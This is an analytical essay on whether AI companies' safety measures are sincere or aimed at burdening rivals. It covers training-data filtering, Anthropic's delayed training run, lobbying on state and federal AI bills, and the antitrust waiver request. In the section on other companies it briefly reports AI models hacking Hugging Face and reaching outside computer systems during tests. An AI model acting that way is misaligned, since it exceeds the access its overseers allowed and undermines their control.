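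Critics of such laws reply that thresholds can fall. According to a California Legislature analysis, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend any changes. But it cannot change them itself, and legislators removed an earlier provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Lowering the revenue threshold would therefore take a new law. The computing threshold is more likely to become stricter in practice, because 10^26 calculations will cost less as chips improve, so more developers will reach that level even if the number stays the same.

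Critics also argue that customers can pass duties down to firms that the law exempts. A bank that buys AI from several companies might ask all of them for the documents that the law requires only from the largest. The small suppliers would then have to pay to produce them or lose the contract. This is plausible, and a revenue threshold would not prevent it. But a cautious bank might ask for the same documents without the law, so critics would need to show that the law made such requests more common.

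The difference between fixed and proportional costs suggests that a partial exemption from data-cleaning rules would be better than a complete one. Legislators could excuse small developers from audits and detailed documentation but still require them to run a published filter. Exempting them from the filter too would save them little more, and the public would lose whatever protection the filter gave.

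### Open-weight developers

Open-weight models limit how much any developer can gain by raising its rivals' costs. Customers who can download a capable model and run it themselves are less likely to accept a higher price from a company that sells access. In the formula above, this makes d larger and the price rise smaller. Developers of closed models, who keep the parameters private, would therefore gain most from a rule that also removed the open-weight alternative. Stigler expected industries to want the state to remove substitutes in this way.

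The effect on open-weight developers would depend on whether the law required them to filter their data or to guarantee a result. They could comply with a duty to filter as easily as anyone else, apart from the fixed costs. But if the law required that nobody be able to restore the dangerous knowledge after release, an open-weight developer probably could not guarantee it, because someone with suitable text may be able to reverse the filtering cheaply. A closed developer could control who fine-tunes its model and screen what users ask. A rule that seemed to treat everyone equally could therefore end open release in practice, and a company that wanted that outcome could defend the rule entirely on safety grounds.

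A $500 million revenue threshold would protect only some open-weight developers. A research group such as EleutherAI would fall far below it, but Meta would exceed it even if it gave a model away and earned nothing from it directly. Some firms that download and modify an open-weight model would be in the position of the specialist in Laufer and colleagues' theoretical model. If these firms alone had to make the model safe, the original developer would have less reason to filter the training data, and the firms would have to remove dangerous knowledge after training.

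Filtering could also make open release defensible. If legislators worry that anyone can strip the safeguards from a published model, its developer can reply that the model was never trained on some of the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* supports this defence, since it found that filtered models resisted fine-tuning meant to restore the missing knowledge. A modest filtering duty might therefore suit open-weight developers better than the likely alternatives, such as restrictions on release. The defence is strongest for subjects where text for that fine-tuning is hard to find, and much weaker where the data is public, as with viral protein sequences.

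## Safety as a signal to customers, recruits and investors

Even where no law mentions data cleaning, it can help a company win the trust of customers, recruits and investors, who have to judge the company by its public statements and actions.

### When an action separates careful firms from careless ones

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence asked how employers can identify able applicants when every applicant claims to be able. In his model, a degree can distinguish them even if it teaches nothing useful. Less able people find studying harder, so at the right level of difficulty only able people think a degree is worth the effort. The degree is a costly signal, an action that is informative because people without the claimed quality would not find it worth imitating.

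For AI companies, an action separates the careful from the careless when:

cost to a careful firm < reward for seeming careful < cost to a careless firm

If a reputation for safety is worth more than the action costs either a careful or a careless firm, both take the action and outsiders learn nothing from it. If the reputation is worth less than the action costs either firm, neither takes it. Outsiders can therefore learn from an expensive action only if it costs the careless firm more than the reputation is worth.

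Two firms that run the same filter spend the same on computing and lose the same documents, but the careful firm's net cost is lower because it wanted a safer model anyway. The careless firm gains only the reputation, and it risks being exposed if outsiders can check the work. The table gives invented costs for a case in which seeming careful is worth $20 million.

| Action | Net cost to a careful firm | Net cost to a careless firm | Who does it |
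|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to filter data, with no details | $0.1 million | $0.1 million | Both |
| Run a narrow filter and publish the method | $1 million | $3 million | Both |
| Run a broad filter and let outsiders test the model | $15 million | $40 million | Only the careful firm |
| Remove all biology and chemistry | $200 million | $300 million | Neither |

An unverified claim costs almost nothing to make, so it is weak evidence about the firm that makes it. Publishing a method that others can check costs more and is more useful to the public, but in this example it still doesn't help outsiders tell the two firms apart, because narrow filters are so cheap.

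Publishing also exposes a company to copying and lawsuits. These risks lead many firms, careful and careless alike, to keep their data secret. A firm that bought all its books has less reason to fear lawsuits from authors than one that pirated them, so a published list of sources may be better evidence of a firm's respect for copyright than of its concern about weapons.

Anthropic's 2025 filtering experiment is a fairly good signal by this standard. The company reported that adding its most accurate classifier made the filter fail, and a firm interested only in appearances could have left that out. But the experiment used test models, so a customer can't use it to check what Anthropic removes from the data for Claude, the model it sells.

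OpenAI's claim to have filtered the data for its 2025 open-weight model is easier to test, because outsiders can train away the model's refusals and check what information about weapons it can give. OpenAI would therefore run some risk of being caught if the claim were false, although outsiders would need an unfiltered version of the same model to be sure that the filter caused any gaps they found. They can't run this test on closed models such as Claude, GPT-4o or Google's Gemini.

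### The race to the top

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company had always tried to "make safety something on which AI companies compete" (Amodei, 2026). He calls this a "race to the top".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks recruits who accept a job to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. He says the same thing sometimes happens with customers and the media.

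In this account, Amodei concedes that Anthropic gains a competitive benefit by hiring people its rivals wanted. He argues that the public benefits too, because the rivals then adopt the practice. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks a profitable safety practice must be insincere. But the evidence is his own recollection, and he doesn't say which practices spread or which companies copied them.

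In Spence's terms, the race to the top succeeds when every company adopts a practice and it stops working as a signal. Recruits can then no longer use it to choose between companies, and the company that started it loses its advantage. The public gains if rivals adopt the practice, but gains little if they only announce it.

A company can easily claim to filter its training data without really doing so. Before joining, a recruit can see whether the company publishes reports on its models' risks, but can't see its filters. Staff who work closely enough with the data to check may later find out that the claim was false, and they can leave or complain. Misleading recruits is therefore riskier for a company than misleading customers, which gives these recruits some power to hold the company to its claim.

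Embedded evaluators are a recent example of one AI company copying another's safety commitment. These are outside researchers who get employee-like access to a company so they can judge its safety work. Anthropic committed to this in September, and OpenAI matched the commitment within days. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who has followed both companies closely, credits Anthropic with doing good things "at substantial cost" but calls some of its other choices deeply disappointing. In his review of Amodei's second essay, he writes that neither company is giving evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

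Mowshowitz also doubts part of the recruiting story. Candidates know that Anthropic looks for people who fit its culture, so they may say a practice matters to them to please the company. Rivals would then get a false idea of how much recruits care about that practice. He thinks this usually does good anyway, since it encourages rivals to adopt good practices.

Mowshowitz's larger objection concerns Anthropic's position in the industry. Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, because it has more influence over the others, and he admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. This argument is convenient for Anthropic because it makes commercial success a safety strategy. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think spreading them justifies speeding up the field. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a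 company in second place could still start a race to the top.

### Whether customers and investors pay for safety

There is little public evidence that customers pay for safety, and much of what exists suggests that they don't. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz considers this slow by the company's standards and attributes much of the slowness to the quality of its models, which many users liked less than OpenAI's. If he is right, a reputation for caution did not stop customers from comparing products. But this is one person's interpretation of one quarter, and sales might have been lower without that reputation.

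Anthropic treats safety as a cost. Amodei writes that the company has "given up revenue" many times to follow its mission, and the company has warned investors that safety measures could reduce its revenue. Customers may well pay something for safety, but if they paid enough to cover its cost, Anthropic would not be making a sacrifice.

Customers may punish failures more than they reward caution. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's share prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if its own models were not to blame. Anthropic therefore expects the public to struggle to tell careful firms from careless ones after a disaster.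 This gives it a commercial reason to want safer rivals, apart from any wish to burden them.

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Of its 335 pages, 93 list risks to the business, whereas SpaceX used 38. The length is weak evidence of candour, because companies going public commonly disclose long lists of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A warning also helps protect a company from lawsuits if the risk comes true, so even careless firms have a reason to write one.

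*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company lists Amodei's reputation among its risks. Anthropic evidently thinks his reputation has commercial value, though the warning does not show how much of that value comes from safety.

The founders' letter in Anthropic's prospectus describes the company as "a deeply values-driven organization". But Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound as much like a normal business as possible. If investors paid extra for safety, the company would have had good reason to stress that willingness. The share sale raised $81 billion, the most on record. Because investors were also buying a fast-growing business, the sum shows little more than that the warnings did not put off enough of them to matter.

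### The promise that Anthropic dropped

When Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, it pledged to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

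Anthropic's pledge to pause was always a weak signal, because such a promise improves a company's reputation at once but requires no sacrifice until the company has to stop. Anthropic had written the policy and could rewrite it, so a careless firm could have made the same promise and planned to drop it later. Anthropic also benefited as soon as someone joined because of the pledge, even if it later dropped the pledge.

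Anthropic announced the change openly. A firm that cared only about its image might have kept the wording and ignored it, which would probably have attracted less criticism. There is also a serious argument for the change. If one careful company stops while careless ones carry on, the careless ones take the lead and the public may be no safer. But that argument was just as strong in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise without the exception.

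### The delayed training run

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Eleven days later, in his second essay, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It was meant to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment.

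The delay at least partly involves data cleaning. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic is strengthening its pretraining data to improve alignment, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company is reviewing the data. Neither describes what Anthropic is removing, adding or rewriting. The evidence that filtering removes scientific knowledge from small models offers only limited support, because the stated aim is better behaviour.

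Investors had already heard about a delay. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* compares the essay with the prospectus and treats both as describing the same delay, which the dates support. The table shows how Anthropic described it each time.

| | Prospectus, 26 October | Essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Length | "More than a month" | At least six weeks, with an extension if safety work falls short |
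| Purpose | Protecting the model from theft | Protecting the model from theft and improving alignment |
| How Anthropic presents the cost | A risk to revenue and to its position against rivals | A substantial concession for a higher standard of safety |

Protecting a model from theft is a weak signal of concern for the public. A stolen model could do harm, but a company that cared only about profit would also guard its most valuable asset. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the prospectus also mentioned protecting intellectual property. The work on alignment and training data would be better evidence, but Anthropic gave that reason only in the later account. Anthropic may have left it out of the prospectus because lawyers prefer narrow statements, or it may have widened the purpose after deciding to wait.

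Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original schedule and won't see the day training starts, and the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The blog also points out that Anthropic kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September and two more models followed on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading.

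The prospectus makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the account entirely, as Tech Trenches accepts. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over a materially false registration statement without proving that it meant to deceive them. This liability falls mainly on firms that lie, as a credible signal requires. However, the protection covers only the facts that Anthropic stated. A court could examine whether the company postponed the training, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether six weeks of work had improved alignment.

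Nobody outside Anthropic knows what the delay cost. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, training a frontier model can cost many millions of dollars, but a delay mostly postpones that spending. The main loss is time with a better product on the market. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would raise sales by a tenth, six weeks without it would mean nearly $800 million in lost sales.

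That would be a large sacrifice, but the reward for seeming careful could be just as large. If a reputation for caution had raised Anthropic's share price by 1 per cent, the company would have received about $800 million more from the sale. Both percentages are guesses, and they show only that a delay costing hundreds of millions of dollars could still be profitable. If it were, a careless firm might choose to delay too.

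Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, but this does not establish that investors saw the delay as harmless or welcome. They had known about a delay for five weeks. According to Tech Trenches, index funds also had to buy the shares that day because the index provider MSCI was adding them to its global indexes. The essay also described how Claude was helping Anthropic replace other companies' software, and Mynavi News links this to a fall in the shares of Salesforce, Adobe and Workday. Investors may have been reacting to Claude's abilities more than to Anthropic's caution.

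Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that lost six weeks in a year would still make much more progress than it had the year before. But Anthropic's rivals may have sped up too, in which case losing six weeks would shrink its lead by more than it used to.

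Anthropic held back an earlier model, Mythos, for longer. Tech Trenches quotes a post in which Amodei wrote that the company had delayed it from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Delaying a finished product is a better signal than delaying a training run, because the company gives up immediate sales and customers can see that the product is missing.

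Moving staff to safety work also takes them away from other work. According to Mathur, Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others, about 2 per cent of its roughly 5,300 employees. Senior team leaders are among those now moving. Colleagues and recruits will know whether these people have really changed jobs, so this claim is harder to fake than one about a training schedule. Some of the work also benefits Anthropic commercially, since it includes fixing thousands of security flaws in the company's own systems.

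Amodei also announced that for 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. He wants the law to require a longer wait. Safety and security research are exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects count. Like the old pledge, the rule is weaker as a signal because Anthropic can reinterpret or drop it without anyone else's agreement.

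Outside shareholders would struggle to force Anthropic to shorten a delay. The founders jointly hold a share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board. This gives the founders room to accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but it also means that shareholders can't hold them to a safety promise. Mowshowitz thinks that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from before the listing, argues that Anthropic has sometimes made sacrifices for its principles, but asks who will have the authority to stop training at a public company and whether anyone would notice if they used it.

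### Signals from other companies

OpenAI also paused some training in 2026, after its models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The pause may have been costly, but it is a weaker signal than an unprompted one, because even a careless company would have wanted to reassure regulators and customers afterward. NDTV reports that Anthropic, too, suspended some security evaluations and paused its riskier training environments after four of its models reached outside computer systems during tests.

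Reports on a model's risks can be a better signal when they contain unwelcome findings. Mowshowitz has found embarrassing admissions in reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, and occasionally from Google. A careless company would have more to admit, so honest reporting should harm it more. But a company can publish a long report that admits nothing. Mowshowitz can't see how a law could define these reports in a way that xAI or Meta couldn't get around, and he thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could get around it too if they chose.

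Meta gave up one chance to signal caution when it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, but the refusal doesn't show that it is careless. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so a reputation for careful training may be worth less to it than to a company that sells access to its models. When the reward is small, even a careful firm may decide that a signal isn't worth sending. A company that filters its training data may stay silent about it for the same reason.

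## What companies did when governments proposed rules

A company that wanted to capture regulation would have to ask legislators for something, and such requests often become public. Outsiders can compare them with what they would expect such a company to ask for. Nearly all of this evidence concerns AI safety laws in general, so it supports only indirect conclusions about data cleaning.

### What the accusation predicts

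Sacks alleges that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain rules that damage startups. If he is right, we should expect the company to support laws that cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic. We should also expect it to prefer audits to liability. An audit is mostly a fixed cost that a large firm can absorb, while a lawsuit after a disaster could cost a large firm billions, more than a small firm has to lose. We should expect Anthropic to want preemption, a national law that bars states from making their own rules on the same matter, so that states can't undo what it wins in Congress. We should also expect its private requests to benefit it more than its public ones.

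Support for preemption is the weakest of these signs. A company that is not trying to harm its rivals could want preemption because one national law is cheaper to follow than many state laws. A company could also want it simply to keep regulation weak, which is the kind of capture that most worried the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed. Support for expensive rules would be much better evidence for Sacks's version.

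### Europe and SB 1047

OpenAI privately asked the EU for lighter rules before its chief executive, Sam Altman, became known for asking for stricter ones. In September 2022 it sent officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was "not a high-risk system" by itself. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should consider licensing the most capable models. TIME obtained the paper and reported on it the following month. OpenAI may have believed both that GPT-3 was safe and that later models would need licences.

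Google and Microsoft argued that the EU should put most duties on companies that use general-purpose models in risky applications. This would have shifted costs, including the cost of dealing with hazardous knowledge in a model, more to customers than to rivals.

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, gave companies a better chance to burden competitors. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required safety plans, a way to shut a model down and, in a later version, yearly outside audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI wrote to Wiener that such rules should come from the federal government, and Meta objected that the bill would discourage companies from releasing models openly. Elon Musk supported it, although it would probably have covered his company, xAI.

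In a letter of July 2024, Anthropic proposed dropping from the bill a planned state agency and most of the powers to punish a company before any harm occurred. It wanted the law instead to hold companies liable for catastrophes, and to treat the quality of a company's safety plan as a factor in whether it had taken reasonable care. Wiener accepted several of the suggestions. On 21 August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill the next month.

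In its July letter, Anthropic asked for more reliance on liability and less on advance enforcement, which contradicts the prediction about audits and liability. Anthropic may only have wanted a light law, since liability for a catastrophe costs nothing until one happens. Wanting a light law would still be a different aim from burdening startups, and the three largest companies didn't want the bill.

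### State laws and preemption since 2025

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, in September 2025, and KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to do so. The bill would require the biggest developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the governor's office within 15 days. In its endorsement, Anthropic praised the exemption for smaller companies and argued that without the law, competition could lead developers to cut back their safety programmes. This argument gives a company a reason to want rules for its competitors, even if the rules don't cost them more than they cost the company itself.

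Complying with SB 53 probably took Anthropic little extra work. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic said it formalised practices that "responsible labs already voluntarily follow". The company wrote a separate document to comply with the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Mowshowitz takes this as a warning that a developer can write one document for the law and another that it actually uses. As the first prediction requires, a developer without a safety framework would have had more to do than Anthropic, but OpenAI, Google and Microsoft already had one.

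OpenAI tried to avoid a separate set of state requirements. In August 2025 it asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, both of which OpenAI had already committed to. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed again in 2026 over AI safety provisions in a Massachusetts bill. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, Anthropic supports the bill, while OpenAI wrote to legislators to object to its AI language and suggest a requirement closer to one in Illinois.

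The companies' public positions on preemption were furthest apart in 2025. In March, OpenAI and Google each asked the White House to support federal preemption of state AI laws, and OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. In May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed the moratorium in a New York Times article on 5 June. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* quotes his warning that it would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop." He wanted a national standard requiring leading developers to disclose their safety policies, as Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation* also reported. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium.

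Supporters of preemption tried again that winter. In December, Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute wrote in *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos* that House leaders had tried to add it to an unrelated defence bill. He blamed "a handful of Silicon Valley executives" for the campaign. President Trump then signed an order directing the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the technology industry welcomed the order, but Democrats and some Republicans from Trump's movement opposed it.

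Anthropic, which Sacks accused of regulatory capture, opposed preemption in 2025, while two of its largest rivals asked for it. Anthropic did want a federal standard, but a company interested only in a single, convenient law could have joined the campaign for the moratorium or stayed silent.

### Political spending

Leading the Future, a fund that opposes much state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

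In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action. Anthropic said the group would oppose preemption of state laws unless Congress passed stronger safeguards, and would support export controls on advanced chips. The gift was a small sacrifice for Anthropic, which brings in $20 million in less than three hours at the rate of its third-quarter revenue.

In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Teddy Schleifer's report that Meta put $65 million into the 2026 midterm elections and later got $25 million refunded. Mowshowitz sees the refund as a sign that the opponents of regulation were losing ground, but Meta's reason isn't public.

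The donations make it hard to call only one side self-interested. Andreessen Horowitz would gain if its startups faced fewer rules, and Brockman, OpenAI's president, would gain if OpenAI did. However, Brockman gave his own money, and OpenAI's official position on national regulation has since changed.

### The calls for regulation in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic moved from supporting disclosure laws to asking for binding controls. In his essay that month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that disclosure had been the right approach while the risks were uncertain, but that governments should now regulate AI more like aircraft. He proposed mandatory testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He also proposed letting governments block models that posed unacceptable risks, with safeguards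 against political favouritism.

Anthropic published a legislative framework alongside the essay. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that it proposed fines linked to a company's global revenue, rising with repeated violations. Fines that scale with revenue don't favor large companies the way a fixed cost does. The framework would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. On 10 June, Anthropic also told Congress not to block state laws unless Congress passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

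OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, Reuters reported. That week, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that a Senate bill was gaining support after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about AI. Legislators were therefore already working on a bill when OpenAI called for rules. The company may have changed its mind because the risks had grown, or because national rules had become more likely and it wanted to influence them.

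Three days later, Amodei published a three-step plan. First, every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do alone. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments, including China's.

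On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee, and nobody can enforce it in court. Companies that disagreed about almost every binding law signed it, so a company's signature is weak evidence of what it wants from legislators.

Amodei outlined a law with five elements in his second essay, on 30 November. Diario TI, a Spanish-language news site, summarises them:

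- Developers would assess a frontier model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block their training, release or internal use.
- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next frontier models, except for safety work.
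- Regulators would block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period could hurt Anthropic badly by interrupting the help it gets from AI. METR's researchers attribute much of Anthropic's faster progress to that help, according to an Associated Press article carried by WPXI. But a proposal in an essay places no burden on the company until a legislature acts on it, and for now Anthropic follows a 14-day version of the rule.

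OpenAI published its own plan within hours. According to Diario TI, the plan relies on standards agreed among companies and gives the government no specific role. Less than three months earlier, OpenAI had asked for mandatory national rules. The two positions are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI sees the standards as temporary.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Between the two essays, Politico obtained a draft federal law that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating the draft. The table compares the draft's terms with what Amodei proposed before and after it.

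| | June 2026 | October draft | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Congress should override them only with a rigorous federal law | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Federal law should mainly set a minimum, and states could usually go further |
| Stopping a model | Government could block one that posed unacceptable risks | The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the danger was imminent | Regulators could block training, release or internal use |
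| Who tests | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Private evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | Government agencies or licensed outsiders |

The draft allowed a model to be stopped only if the danger involved more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger also had to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft left out automated research, the fourth risk on Amodei's June list. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that companies could pay their evaluators directly, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

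Many of the draft's harshest critics wanted stronger regulation. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz accuses the company of protecting its business at the expense of safety, and collects reactions from others. Nathan Calvin, of the campaign group Encode, argued that the draft would make it harder for a court to restrict a dangerous model, because state courts would lose some of their powers. Bores pointed out that the draft didn't meet the condition in Anthropic's own June framework, which accepted preemption only in exchange for a federal law at least as strong as the framework. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, but weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill already before Congress. He also objected that the government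 wouldn't license the evaluators, so they could compete to offer the least demanding audit.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. He said some members of Congress would not accept a law without preemption, and that the draft left states in charge of child protection, whistleblowers and common-law liability. The damage thresholds came from California law. He accepted that the language on preemption needed changes and said Anthropic was still working on rules for evaluators and for the pace of development.

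This is the best evidence that Anthropic asked for more convenient terms in private than it had in public. Negotiation explains part of the difference, because a company that needs votes has to offer compromises. But Anthropic put the compromises in its opening text, when, Mowshowitz argues, support for regulation was growing. The November essay repaired much of the damage, but it came six weeks after the leak, so it isn't evidence of what the company would have accepted if the draft had stayed private.

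The draft's reported terms would protect every frontier developer from state legislatures and from sudden federal action, and none of them would place a heavier burden on small rivals. Some of Anthropic's critics say it wants too much regulation, and others say it wants too little. The draft supports only the second criticism, which differs from Sacks's accusation.

### The request for an antitrust waiver

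Antitrust law prohibits certain agreements between competitors that restrain trade, such as agreements to limit output. In September, Amodei asked for a waiver to let frontier developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, writes that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours. Sacks replied in the post that Townhall reproduces: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel."

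Sacks is right that either company could slow down alone without a waiver, as Anthropic has since done by delaying a training run. But in the same post he told both companies that the easiest course was "to agree not to build" superintelligence, and such an agreement could raise antitrust problems. Nicholas Felstead, a legal scholar, argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of antitrust law could deter even useful cooperation, such as joint safety tests, and warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. A safety motive may not protect the companies, since in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's defence that competitive bidding would endanger public safety.

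Four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. The lawsuit doesn't prove that the companies broke the law, but it shows why they might want protection before they talk.

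It is less clear how much protection the companies want. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei's call for "a narrow waiver" covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". But Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a "broad exemption". If Koenig's description is accurate, this is another case of a private request going further than a public one, though it doesn't show that Anthropic made the broader request.

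The American Conservative gives the fullest version of the cartel argument. Cartels tend to collapse because each member can profit by secretly producing more than it agreed to, so members need a way to catch cheats. The magazine says railway companies once solved this problem by lobbying for the publication of their rates, and that embedded evaluators would solve it for AI companies. Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace, and writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

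The comparison to a cartel is a good one, but an honest safety agreement would also need ways to prevent cheating, because a company that slowed down while its rivals cheated would lose its lead without making the public safer. Evidence that the companies had agreed on prices or divided up customers would distinguish a cartel from a safety agreement, but nobody has produced any.

Pacing could also help a smaller developer catch up while the leaders wait, at least until its own models reach the same thresholds. The magazine claims that regulation would "strangle new companies in the cradle", but it ignores the exemptions in Anthropic's proposals, which leave out most startups. It also argues that the companies want to spend less because they lose money, but its evidence of growing losses concerns OpenAI. The argument is weak for Anthropic, which had just reported two profitable quarters in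 a row, as Dave Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026).

Some critics accept the danger but reject the antitrust waiver. Karpf agrees that a commercial race could produce terrible results, but doesn't think the company winning it should set the rules. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for a waiver "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose another way to organise safety talks. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that legislators, regulators and some smaller technology companies also worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Unlike a broad waiver, one limited to safety, with officials present at the talks and a fixed end date, would answer much of this concern.

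### Liability and the independence of evaluators

Sacks also accused the companies of wanting an approval process that "supersedes product liability". The charge doesn't match Anthropic's published position. In passages of the November essay quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei writes that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that compliance "should not protect AI companies from liability". Cimino said much the same about the October draft. Amodei wrote after Sacks made the charge and could have been responding to it, but Anthropic had already asked for more reliance on liability in its 2024 letter about SB 1047.

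Amodei wants developers to pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility shared according to fault. This standard is easier on developers, including his own company, than strict liability, under which a company can owe damages even if it was careful. It also lets a developer defend itself in court with evidence of care, such as a data filter. Keeping damages answers Sacks but not Calvin, whose complaint about the draft concerned court orders to stop a model. Those orders can prevent harm, while damages only compensate for it.

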